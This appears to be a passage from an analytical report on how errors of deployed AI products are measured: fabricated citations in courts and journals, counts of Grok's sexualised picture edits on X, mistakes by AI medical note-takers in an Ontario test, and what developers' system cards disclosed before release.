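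It is hard to tell whether such penalties work. New cases fell during 2026, but either more careful lawyers or better chatbots could explain that. Some people have repeated the error even after a warning. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court not to repeat the error and cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Penalties for lawyers also do little to warn people who represent themselves, who may never have heard of those penalties.

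In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist. The Next Web called it the first formal penalty of its kind by a major preprint platform. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", and that software looks for suspect papers and readers can report others. Afterwards, arXiv may accept only peer-reviewed work from the author, typically until three such papers have gone through. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). Zhao and colleagues' data end nine months before the announcement, so they cannot show whether the rule has had any effect.

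ACL (2026) rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 meeting because they contained nonexistent references. Software flagged the references during final checks, and senior organisers confirmed that they did not exist. Some authors had probably booked their travel by then, but the rejections kept the references out of the proceedings. ACL's sister conference EMNLP arranged to screen every reference in every 2026 submission, according to GPTZero, which supplies the software. Authors whose papers contain an unverifiable reference also risk exclusion from the 2027 conference.

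Journals have been slower to act on papers already in print. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. Many publishers may not have known about the errors before the audit, but a Springer Nature journal had still not corrected a fake reference a year after publication, even though Retraction Watch had reported on it. The reference credited a nonexistent article to a founder of Retraction Watch (Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026)). Taylor & Francis did retract an editorial by the editors of one of its journals (Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026)).

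Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because they hold its authors responsible for everything in it. But Topaz prefers a correction when a paper has only one or two invented references and they have little bearing on its findings. Many affected papers may fit that description, since 91% had no more than two.

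More journals now screen new manuscripts. *The Lancet* uses software to look for unverifiable references, and may reject a paper over them even after accepting it. But its deputy editor Sabine Kleinert told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that current tools cannot reliably recognise the most realistic invented references.

False alarms are the larger practical problem. Badalova and Mayr tested five free checking tools on 104 references, of which 33 were fabricated or otherwise faulty. RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues built for their own audit, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones. The test used three documents, so other papers might give quite different results.

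Even a much better tool would raise mostly false alarms, because fabricated references are rare. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts with 50 references each, and 0.27% of the references, or 135, are fabricated. A tool that caught all 135 but also flagged 1% of the real references would raise about 500 false alarms. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of running their software at about four cents a paper in one large scan, so most of the expense is paying people to check the results.

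### Why these rates are so much lower than in experiments

When researchers ask chatbots for references, the fabricated share is often above 10% and sometimes above 50%. In published papers it is below 2% even on SSRN. These results are compatible, because experiments count only references from a chatbot, while audits also count all the references that authors found themselves. Authors, reviewers and editors also remove some of the invented ones. In simplified form:

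fabricated share in print = a × f × (1 − c)

Here a is the share of references that authors take from chatbots, f is the share of those that the chatbots invented, and c is the share of invented references caught before publication. The formula leaves out invented references from other sources, such as paper mills that don't use chatbots.

An audit measures only the share of published references that are invented, and chatbots with very different error rates can produce the same share. Suppose people catch 70% of invented references before publication. If authors take 2% of their references from a chatbot that invents 45% of them, the invented share in print is 0.02 × 0.45 × 0.3, or 0.27%. If they take 30% from a chatbot that invents only 3%, the share is also 0.27%, although the first chatbot invents references 15 times as often.

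The formula also explains how invented references could become more common in print while chatbots improved. If a new version invented references half as often but authors used it for three times as many references, the share of published references that are invented would rise by 50%.

Published papers rarely show which product supplied a reference, and authors may use several. Charlotin's database has a column for the AI tool, but the entry for the British immigration case is only "Implied". AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people responsible had most often used chatbots. Even if every decision named the product, the most popular chatbot could appear most often just because more people use it. A developer could use its records to measure f for its own product by drawing a random sample of real conversations, with suitable privacy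 safeguards, and looking up every reference in them.

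## Counts of errors in images and transcripts from live products

Outsiders can count a live product's errors only if they can see what it produces. The chatbot Grok posted its edited pictures publicly on the social network X, so researchers could collect thousands of them. AI note-takers in doctors' offices write into confidential medical records, and the most detailed public figures on their errors come from a staged test.

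### Three counts of Grok's pictures

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which has its own account on X. Users could reply to someone's photograph, ask Grok to alter it, and get the result as a public post. X introduced a new editing feature on December 29, 2025, according to the news aggregator Newswav, and users soon began asking for sexualised versions of photographs of real people, including children.

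*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, used data from an analytics company to measure a surge in the images Grok posted. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31, when Musk shared examples of sexualised edits, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days.

The reporters ran 525,000 of the pictures through two AI models, one to detect women and one to identify sexual images, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the pictures were sexualised images of women, and called this estimate conservative.

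The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, judged 12,995 (65%) of a random sample of 20,000 pictures to be sexualised. From this it estimated a total of 3,002,712 sexualised pictures, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and a court dismissed the case. The newspaper's separate count is therefore a useful check on the Center's.

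A third count came from AI Forensics, a European research group. Its study, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), used Google's Gemini model to describe 20,000 pictures, most of them from before the peak.

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 | December 25 to January 1 |
| Pictures examined | 525,000 (January 1–7 only) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
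| What counted | Sexual pictures of women | Men, women or children in sexual poses or revealing clothes, including swimwear | Anyone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini |
| Share of pictures | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | None given |

### Why the totals differ

Much of the gap between 1.8 and 3 million arises because the researchers counted different groups of people. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. That is about 43% of all the pictures, close to the newspaper's 41%. If 81% of the Center's three million pictures also showed women, that would be about 2.4 million. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* puts the Center's figure for women lower, at almost two million, which would nearly close the gap.

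Swimwear probably accounts for some of the rest. The Center counted any picture of someone in a swimsuit as sexualised, so its total would have included a holiday photograph of someone in a swimsuit even if the user had only asked for a different beach. The newspaper used a model to classify pictures as sexual or not, and such models often don't flag ordinary swimwear.

Sampling error hardly affects the main figure. With 20,000 random pictures, a share of 65% is accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 pictures in an estimate of three million. The error matters more for rare categories. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated that Grok had posted more than 23,000. With sampling error, the range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

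Bouchaud found only 30 pictures of girls or very young women in minimal clothing in a sample of the same size. That difference is too large to be due to chance. The two samples cover different days, and it is hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 20.

Errors by the software also affect common and rare categories differently:

measured share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true share of sexualised pictures, s is the share of those that the software catches, and f is the share of other pictures that it wrongly flags. Suppose s is 90% and f is 10%. If the true share is 65%, the software reports 62%, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If the true share is 0.5%, it reports about 10%, and almost every picture it flags is a false alarm.

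Counting sexualised images of children therefore requires people to check the flagged pictures, as Bouchaud did. Bouchaud also checked the main figures by reviewing 100 pictures by hand, and found the same proportions. A check of that size would reveal a large fault in the software but could easily miss an error of five or even ten percentage points.

The totals also depend on extrapolation. The newspaper examined pictures from seven days and applied the result to nine, which is fairly safe because the two extra days were next to those seven. Neither total covers Grok's own app and website, where users could make pictures in private, so Grok made more sexualised images in those days than it posted on X.

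### What the users had asked for

The Center did not examine the prompts, so its count cannot separate requested from unsolicited sexualised output. The newspaper's percentage does not separate them either.

Other evidence suggests that users asked for much of the sexualised imagery. Conger and colleagues describe users flocking to X with requests to remove clothing. Bouchaud looked at 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that at least a quarter asked for a picture, often with words such as "remove" and "bikini". Nearly all the posts were replies, and 97.5% of those came from someone who had not written the original post.

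In several of Bouchaud's examples, a teenager had posted a photograph of herself with a harmless request, and other people then asked Grok for sexualised versions. These count as requested images because someone prompted Grok for them, even though the girl had not consented to them.

Unlike Lensa and Remini, Grok mostly followed users' instructions, and its safeguards failed to block requests they should have blocked. This was partly due to what xAI chose to allow. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok typically refused to produce nudes but would put the subject of a photograph in revealing clothes.

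Unsolicited images could still be numerous. If just one in a hundred of the Center's three million pictures went beyond the user's request, that would be 30,000, far more than all the published complaints about headshot apps. The requests and replies were both public, so researchers could take a random sample of sexualised pictures and read the request that led to each. None of the three counts separates unsolicited pictures from requested ones in this way.

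The counts also don't measure how often Grok's safeguards failed, because they exclude requests that Grok refused. Three million sexualised images would mean a failure rate of 75% if users had requested four million, but 10% if they had requested 30 million. The surge after December 31 probably reflects a change in what people asked for more than a change in the model.

### X's response

In early January, X warned from its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On January 8 or 9 (reports differ), X limited the image feature to paying customers, and the number of pictures fell sharply.

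On January 14 X went further, saying it would stop anyone from using Grok's account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing and that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced one-piece swimsuits and leotards. The limits did not apply to Grok's app or website, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions reports that the app was still undressing people in photographs.

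These changes show that X could block many of the requests within about two weeks of the surge, but not whether anyone at xAI had tried such requests before launch.

### What regulators have found

Several countries banned Grok in January, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The US government did little at first, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026), though California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14.

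Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, also opened an investigation into X in January and can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. By October 14, Ofcom had moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law but had not reached a decision, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some users could view pornography on X without proving their age, and X had since fixed this.

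The same article reports, citing Reuters, that Grok still made sexualised images when users said that the people shown had not consented. It does not name the tester or give the date of the test, so the finding may predate Grok's latest restrictions.

The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. It concerns the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to look for risks in their services and reduce them. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under this law mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

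Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely tied to it. If the Commission agrees, X's error was leaving Grok out of the assessment altogether, which is more basic than testing it badly. Vergnolle also cites a *Washington Post* report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

An EU ban on "nudification" tools began to apply on December 2, 2026. It covers realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026).

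The ban covers more than tools advertised for undressing people in images. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not sell an AI system in the EU unless it has adequate technical safeguards against such images. Developers of general image generators therefore have a legal reason to test whether their systems produce these images before release.

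The ban's definition is much narrower than the Center's. A picture of an adult in a bikini shows no intimate parts, so many of the three million images would probably fall outside the ban, even if they distressed the people in them. But the wording Faisal quotes does not depend on what the user typed. It might therefore cover a headshot app that returned a topless portrait to a customer who wanted a work photograph, although the main targets are tools for undressing other people.

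Enforcement had barely begun by early December. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms. Vergnolle doubts that a new rule will help much if regulators do not enforce existing ones.

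### Whisper in hospitals

An AI note-taker, or AI scribe, records a medical consultation, converts it to text and has a language model draft the note for the patient's record. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that a note-taker from the company Nabla relied on OpenAI's Whisper. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used the note-taker, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed seven million medical visits. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings.

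The investigation's figures on invented text came from engineers and researchers who had used Whisper for recordings such as public meetings, and it did not measure errors in patients' records. Nabla said it knew that Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem. Nabla deleted the original audio to protect patients' data, so nobody could check a suspicious note against what the doctor and patient had said.

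### The Ontario test

Ontario's figures come from a test by Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, which was choosing AI note-takers to recommend to doctors. It gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the notes with the recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario later reviewed their comments and published the results in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

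All 20 approved systems had made mistakes. The audit counts systems, but a doctor would want to know how many notes were wrong. If each company submitted one note per recording, there were 40 notes, and the audit's figures set limits on how many contained each error:

| Error | Systems affected (of 20) | Notes affected (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content, such as a referral nobody had mentioned | 9 (45%) | 9 to 18 |
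| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 (60%) | 12 to 24 |
| Missing details about the patient's mental health | 17 (85%) | 23 |

The last figure is exact because the audit also states that six of the 17 systems left out such details in both tests.

These rates are high, but they come from only two recordings. A single easily confused drug name in one recording could have caused most of the 12 drug errors. Ordinary consultations might include fewer or more such names. The figures also cover only the 20 systems that won approval and leave out the unsuccessful bidders.

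The test may have understated how often the products make errors on a first attempt. The companies produced their notes offline and submitted them with a signed statement that the notes were unedited. The auditor pointed out that a company could still have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result.

Each type of error can also have a different source. A wrong drug name may come from a misheard sound. An invented blood test more likely comes from the language model that writes the note, and that model may also have left out details that were in the transcript. The evaluators judged only the finished notes, so their results do not show which part of a product needs fixing.

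The errors had little weight in the competition. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points in the final scoring, or 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 30%. A company needed 371 points in total but no minimum score for accuracy, so it could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval. The approved companies averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

The buyer, not a developer, ran this test. It found errors before doctors received a product through the scheme, but the buyer did not exclude the products that made them. The auditor recommended giving accuracy and security more weight in future. Supply Ontario disagreed, but said it would set minimum scores and consider live demonstrations.

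Doctors and consultants objected that the results were out of date. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk said it was "not news" that products from 2024 hallucinated, and that every serious user expects a clinician to check the notes. The objection that the results are out of date is reasonable, since speech and language models have improved a great deal since 2024. But the audit did not repeat the test, so it doesn't show how much better the current versions are.

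The second objection depends on doctors checking for errors. Under the guidelines they were supposed to, but the software did not make them confirm that they had. Some errors would also be hard to spot. One note contained "no masses found", although nobody had discussed this in the recording. The phrase is routine in medical records, so a busy doctor could easily overlook it.

### Evidence from clinics

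Studies of AI note-takers in real clinics are more favourable, but they mostly measure things other than errors. Glauser (2026), in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, describes two US studies. In one, at five academic medical centres, doctors with a note-taker spent 16 minutes less on documentation for every eight hours of patient care. In the other, of 263 physicians, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days.

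Both are benefits, but neither shows how accurate the notes were. A tool could save time even if it made many mistakes, especially if doctors did not notice them. Saving 16 minutes over a day of 16 half-hour appointments is one minute per patient, so a doctor who spent an extra minute checking each note against the conversation would save no time.

Glauser also interviewed doctors who use the tools. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, called them highly accurate but had corrected two errors, one that listed a patient from Iran as being from Iraq and one that listed someone who had two drinks a week as a non-drinker. Ian Pun, a family physician who built his own note-taker, said it did not hallucinate when he told it to use only the transcript. That instruction may well help, but it cannot correct errors already in the transcript.

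These doctors can report only the errors they noticed. Their experience is good evidence that the tools are useful and that some mistakes are easy to correct, but weak evidence about the mistakes that remain in patients' records. Some doctors also adapt to the software by repeating important details aloud or spelling out drug names. The simulated doctors in Ontario may not have done this, in which case the test would overstate the number of errors these doctors get.

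Doctors may also avoid using the note-taker in the most difficult conversations. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, does not use one with patients in crisis. About one patient in 20 opts out at the clinic of Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association. A count from live use would leave out these consultations, so it could show fewer missing mental health details than the Ontario test, even if the software were no better.

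### Who has the data for better counts

The Grok counts cover real requests, but outsiders saw only the pictures Grok posted. The Ontario evaluators could tell what each note should have contained because they had the recordings, but they had only two consultations. A good count would cover real use and check each case against a correct answer. The companies are in the best position to produce one.

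xAI can see the requests Grok refused as well as the ones it fulfilled, and it may also have records of private use in the app. It could take a random sample of requests and report how many were sexual, how many of those Grok refused, and how many harmless requests led to a sexualised picture. Researchers outside the company have had trouble getting even public data. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that X blocked a study by the research group AlgorithmWatch of sexualised images on the platform.

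Regulators can demand internal data that researchers cannot get, and several governments asked for it in January. The number of requests Grok refused would be especially useful, because it would show whether the safeguards had worked badly or hardly existed.

Software makers and clinics hold the evidence on errors in medical notes between them. They can compare the software's draft with the version the doctor signed. This takes little effort, but it misses every error the doctor overlooked and counts changes made only for style as errors. To find the overlooked errors, independent clinicians would have to listen to a random sample of consultations, with the patients' consent, and compare them with the signed notes.

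In a sample of 1,000 notes, an error that affects one note in a hundred would turn up about ten times. That is enough to show that the error occurs, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Clinics would also have to keep the recordings until the reviewers had finished, and so weigh patients' privacy against the chance to find mistakes in their records.

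## What developers' own tests found before release

OpenAI knew about all three kinds of error before it released products that made them. Its testers saw DALL·E 3 produce suggestive images in response to innocent requests, its researchers saw Whisper transcribe sentences that nobody had spoken, and it launched ChatGPT with a warning about plausible but wrong answers. In each case it reduced the problem or warned about it, and released the product knowing that some errors remained. The clearest problem it failed to catch before release, the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, was a different kind of error. Other developers have published less about what they found.

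### Suggestive pictures from innocent prompts

Some harmless prompts could produce suggestive images in the early version of DALL·E 3. Examples included a picnic in the park, a close-up of a shocked woman named Sarah with her arms folded, and two men chasing a woman. OpenAI saw this in pictures of both sexes but found it especially noticeable in those of women. It cited the study by Wolfe and colleagues on sexual objectification, so it knew that outside researchers had found the same tendency in related models.

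OpenAI may have made the problem harder to fix when it changed how it filtered the training data. For DALL·E 2, it had used broad filters to remove sexual pictures. Those filters removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw women. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic material. This probably left more mildly suggestive pictures of women in the training data, though OpenAI did not report the effect on the model's output.

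In the trial with early users, some pictures also showed nudity in a medical setting, and the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. If a model tends to draw a young woman when the prompt specifies neither sex nor age, and also tends to sexualise women, many such prompts can produce sexualised pictures.

This trial was the best opportunity to measure how often particular kinds of image appear, because the requests came from real users. OpenAI calculated that public figures appeared in fewer than 2.6% of cases, or about 3,500 images, but gave no rate for suggestive pictures.

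### Building the classifier

OpenAI's main safeguard was an output classifier that checked every finished picture for nudity and sexual content. It combined CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, with a small network that turned CLIP's description of a picture into a safety score.

Most of the work went into the training examples. OpenAI first labelled pictures by their prompts, counting any picture from a forbidden prompt as sexual. This produced many wrong labels, because a forbidden prompt can still give a harmless picture. The team then relabelled the pictures with a commercial image checker from Microsoft, after reviewing 1,024 by hand to decide what score should count as sexual.

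The classifier also had difficulty with pictures in which only a small area was sexual. To train it to detect them, OpenAI pasted pieces of sexual pictures into harmless ones, covering a fifth of the area. It also pasted harmless pieces into other pictures so that the classifier could not rely on signs of pasting. OpenAI then had the classifier score three overlapping parts of each picture and used the worst score.

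| Classifier | Harmless pictures wrongly flagged | Sexual pictures caught, early trial | Sexual pictures caught, 64 hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 22.3% | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| Better training settings | 16.9% | 83.0% | 10.9% |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's checker | 9.6% | 89.8% | 37.5% |
| More cleaned examples | 10.6% | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| Pasted examples added | 10.4% | 92.5% | 64.1% |
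| Three parts of each picture checked | 10.4% | 93.9% | 78.1% |

The first version of the classifier caught one of the 64 hard cases, and the last caught 50. But the last version still missed about 6% of the sexual pictures from the trial and wrongly flagged about one in ten harmless pictures from a separate test set. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 pictures were sexual, the classifier would catch 94 of them and also flag about 1,030 harmless pictures.

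Those false alarms may not affect women and men equally. Wolfe and colleagues had found that CLIP associates photographs of professional women with sexual phrases more than photographs of men, and a classifier built on CLIP could have the same bias. Separate false-alarm rates for women and men would show whether it does, but OpenAI published only the overall rate.

### Trying again instead of refusing

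With so many false alarms, blocking every flagged picture would have spoiled a lot of ordinary requests. OpenAI therefore had the system make a new picture from the same prompt, using the classifier to steer the generator as it removed the noise. This technique is called *classifier guidance*. In its standard form, each noise estimate changes to

ε(xₜ, t, y) − s × σₜ × ∇ log p(acceptable | xₜ)

The first term is the usual estimate. The symbol ∇ is the small change to the half-finished picture xₜ that would most increase the classifier's confidence that the picture is acceptable. The amount of noise remaining is σₜ, and s sets how strongly the change is applied. The prompt y stays the same, so the user should still get a picnic. OpenAI used its own variant and did not print the equation.

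With this method, a false alarm uses some computing time and may reduce picture quality, but the user still gets a picture. OpenAI found that the method could make borderline pictures more suitable. It planned to keep adjusting the thresholds, because a stronger safeguard could make the pictures worse.

### What the 0.7% measured

OpenAI reported that the launch version's rate of unintended or borderline sexual images had dropped to 0.7% on a set of difficult prompts. These were innocent requests that might lead the model to produce such images, so the rate for everyday prompts was probably lower.

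However, OpenAI did not report the early version's rate on the same prompts, so readers cannot tell whether the rate fell from, say, 20% or only 1%. OpenAI also did not report the number of prompts.

The card's second figure of 0.7%, for pictures of public figures, is better reported because the card also shows how much of the result came from refusals. OpenAI used 500 difficult prompts from the early trial. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component refused another 29.0%. A developer could easily give the same breakdown for suggestive pictures.

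Who judged the pictures also matters. OpenAI's internal tests generally used classifiers to score them. If the classifier that produced the 0.7% figure was also the one guarding the product, the test could not count any picture that classifier had missed. Independent human reviewers might have found more, as the two researchers did when they checked the detector in the study by Wolfe and colleagues.

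### "Car accident" in Copilot Designer

On March 6, 2024, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, made a similar complaint to the company's board and the US Federal Trade Commission about Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator built on DALL·E 3. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that one of the most worrying risks for Jones was the tool adding harmful content to images when the request was harmless. He gave the example of the prompt "car accident", which sometimes produced a picture that included a sexually objectified woman.

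Copilot Designer's sexualised pictures were unsolicited, since the prompt did not mention a person. OpenAI had seen early versions of DALL·E 3 add people to scenes when ChatGPT rewrote the prompt. Something similar may have happened here, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft explained the pictures.

Jones had spent three months trying to get the problems fixed. Microsoft first advised him to take his findings to OpenAI, and he did. In December he posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He took it down after a manager told him Microsoft's lawyers demanded it. He wanted the company to withdraw the tool until it was safer.

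Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns, appreciated his efforts to test its technology, and had recommended that he use its internal reporting channels. In the reply as O'Brien quotes it, Microsoft does not address the "car accident" pictures or say whether it had tested for them.

Jones's letter is consistent with OpenAI's figure of 0.7%. He reported that the problem affected some pictures, but didn't count how many he made or how many were sexualised. Even at a rate below 1%, someone who kept trying would get sexualised pictures. A low average can also include prompts that fail much more often. If seven of 1,000 prompts always gave a sexualised picture and the rest never did, the average would be 0.7%, but a user who typed one of the seven would get such a picture every time.

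OpenAI tested the launch version of its own system, whereas Copilot Designer used the same model with Microsoft's safeguards. Jones said that the core problem lay in DALL·E, but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the issues in Microsoft's tool. OpenAI had warned in its system card that its own two ways of using DALL·E 3 could give different results. The 0.7% figure was therefore some evidence that a company could control the fault, but it did not show whether another company had done so.

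Microsoft could have checked for this fault by running OpenAI's difficult prompts, or a few hundred of its own, through the finished product. It had a description of the fault from October 2023 and an image checker good enough for OpenAI to use in training. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft ran such a test before launch. After Jones reported the pictures, the company knew about them but kept the tool available.

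### Grok's missing test results

xAI appears to have published no results of tests on the image-editing feature that X introduced in December 2025. The model cards it released earlier that year, for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, dealt with the models' behaviour in text. An outsider therefore can't tell whether xAI missed the problem or accepted it.

Grok typically refused to produce nudes but put people in revealing clothes on request. That distinction is unlikely to be accidental, so somebody probably chose a policy that allowed bikinis. If so, the pictures followed the rules, and the mistake was in the rules or in failing to foresee that users would make such pictures from photographs of other people. A few testers typing the obvious requests would have seen the results within minutes.

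### Whisper's published warning

OpenAI's model card for Whisper, published with the model in September 2022, warned that transcripts might include text that nobody had spoken. OpenAI suspected that this happened because the model combined transcribing the sound with predicting the next word from its general knowledge of language. It expected the problem to be worse in languages with little training data. It also advised against using Whisper where errors could lead to bad decisions, and urged developers to test it thoroughly for their own purpose.

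Radford and colleagues described the fault in their paper too. As they made Whisper larger, it confused similar-sounding words less often. The remaining errors in long recordings were less like a human listener's mistakes, and included endless repetition and transcripts unrelated to the audio.

They also built a partial defence into the software. After each 30-second segment, the program looks at the model's estimate that the segment contained no speech, and at how probable the model found its own transcript. It discards the text if both of these hold:

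probability of no speech > 0.6

average log-probability per token < −1

The second condition is met when the model gives its chosen tokens a typical probability below about 37% (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37). The researchers used both conditions because they had found the no-speech estimate unreliable on its own.

This rule can miss stock phrases that nobody said. If Whisper transcribes the hum of a fan as "thanks for watching", it may assign each word a high probability given the one before, because the phrase is familiar. The average is then above the limit, and the program keeps the text even if the model also assigned a fairly high probability to nobody speaking. The rule therefore removes clumsy, improbable sentences more easily than fluent ones, which are more likely to mislead a reader.

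OpenAI knew that Whisper invented text, partly reduced the problem, accepted the rest, and released the model with a warning. The warning gave no rate, so a company choosing a transcription tool could not tell whether to expect one invented sentence in ten recordings or in ten thousand. More than a year later, Koenecke and colleagues published a rate for one set of interviews.

The warning also reached only some of the people it concerned, because OpenAI addressed it to software developers. A patient whose doctor used a note-taker built on Whisper would have had no reason to read a model card.

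### GPT-4o and noisy audio

In the GPT-4o system card, from August 2024, OpenAI reported only anecdotal evidence that poor or noisy audio weakened the model's safeguards. It saw a similar weakening when someone interrupted the model while it was speaking. OpenAI gave no rate for either, and neither observation measured how often the model misheard users.

OpenAI studied another audio fault much more closely. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice. OpenAI trained a classifier to compare the model's speech with the approved voice and stop the output if they differed. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

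The difference in effort is understandable, because a cloned voice could help a fraudster and a classifier can compare the output with a known correct voice. To find a misheard sound, the developer needs to know what was in the recording, which is easy only in simple cases such as silence.

### Tests for invented facts and sources

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with the warning that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It said the fault was hard to fix, partly because training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. The announcement did not specifically mention fabricated references, such as the invented cases that Steven Schwartz cited in court three months later. But given the rates that Walters and Wilder measured in 2023, anyone at OpenAI who asked the chatbot for sources would have seen some.

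Developers have since tested factual accuracy in more detail, but the published tests seldom cover references separately. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, comes close to measuring ordinary use because it covers answers to requests from real ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing switched on.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
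|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, an earlier reasoning model | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column matters because a chatbot can reduce its error rate by saying less. GPT-5 with reasoning made slightly fewer correct claims per answer than o3, but it averaged only about 0.3 incorrect claims, compared with 1.1 for o3. The improvement therefore did not come from short, cautious answers.

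A claim in this test could be a date, a price or a description of a paper. If 2% of claims were references and half of those were invented, invented references would add only one percentage point to the overall error rate, so the chart can't show whether the improvement extended to references.

For its autumn 2026 models, OpenAI reported a harder test that is less like ordinary use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI checked whether Astra made any error in its answer and whether it repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when the models had little time to reason. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the October model GPT-6.1 Terra, lists this as its only hallucination test.

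OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. Users can report only the errors they notice, and they often miss a convincing fabricated reference, so the sample probably contains too few of the most damaging fabrications.

The comparison with earlier models may also overstate the new model's improvement. If an old and a new model each made mistakes on 10% of questions, but on different questions, a test built from the old model's mistakes would make the new model look far better, even though the two were equally reliable. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may well be real, but a random sample of conversations would be a fairer test.

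OpenAI also ran a test closer to the conditions in which chatbots invent sources. It gave each model a task that would normally require a web search, without access to the search tool, and checked whether the final answer disclosed this. With the most time to reason, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. A chatbot that admits it could not search at least warns the user to check its references. But it could pass this test and still list papers that don't exist, because the test does not check the sources.

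In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch. The Astra card's section on hallucinations gives no error rate that the model had to stay below. OpenAI may have such a limit internally, but readers of the card cannot check whether Astra came close to it.

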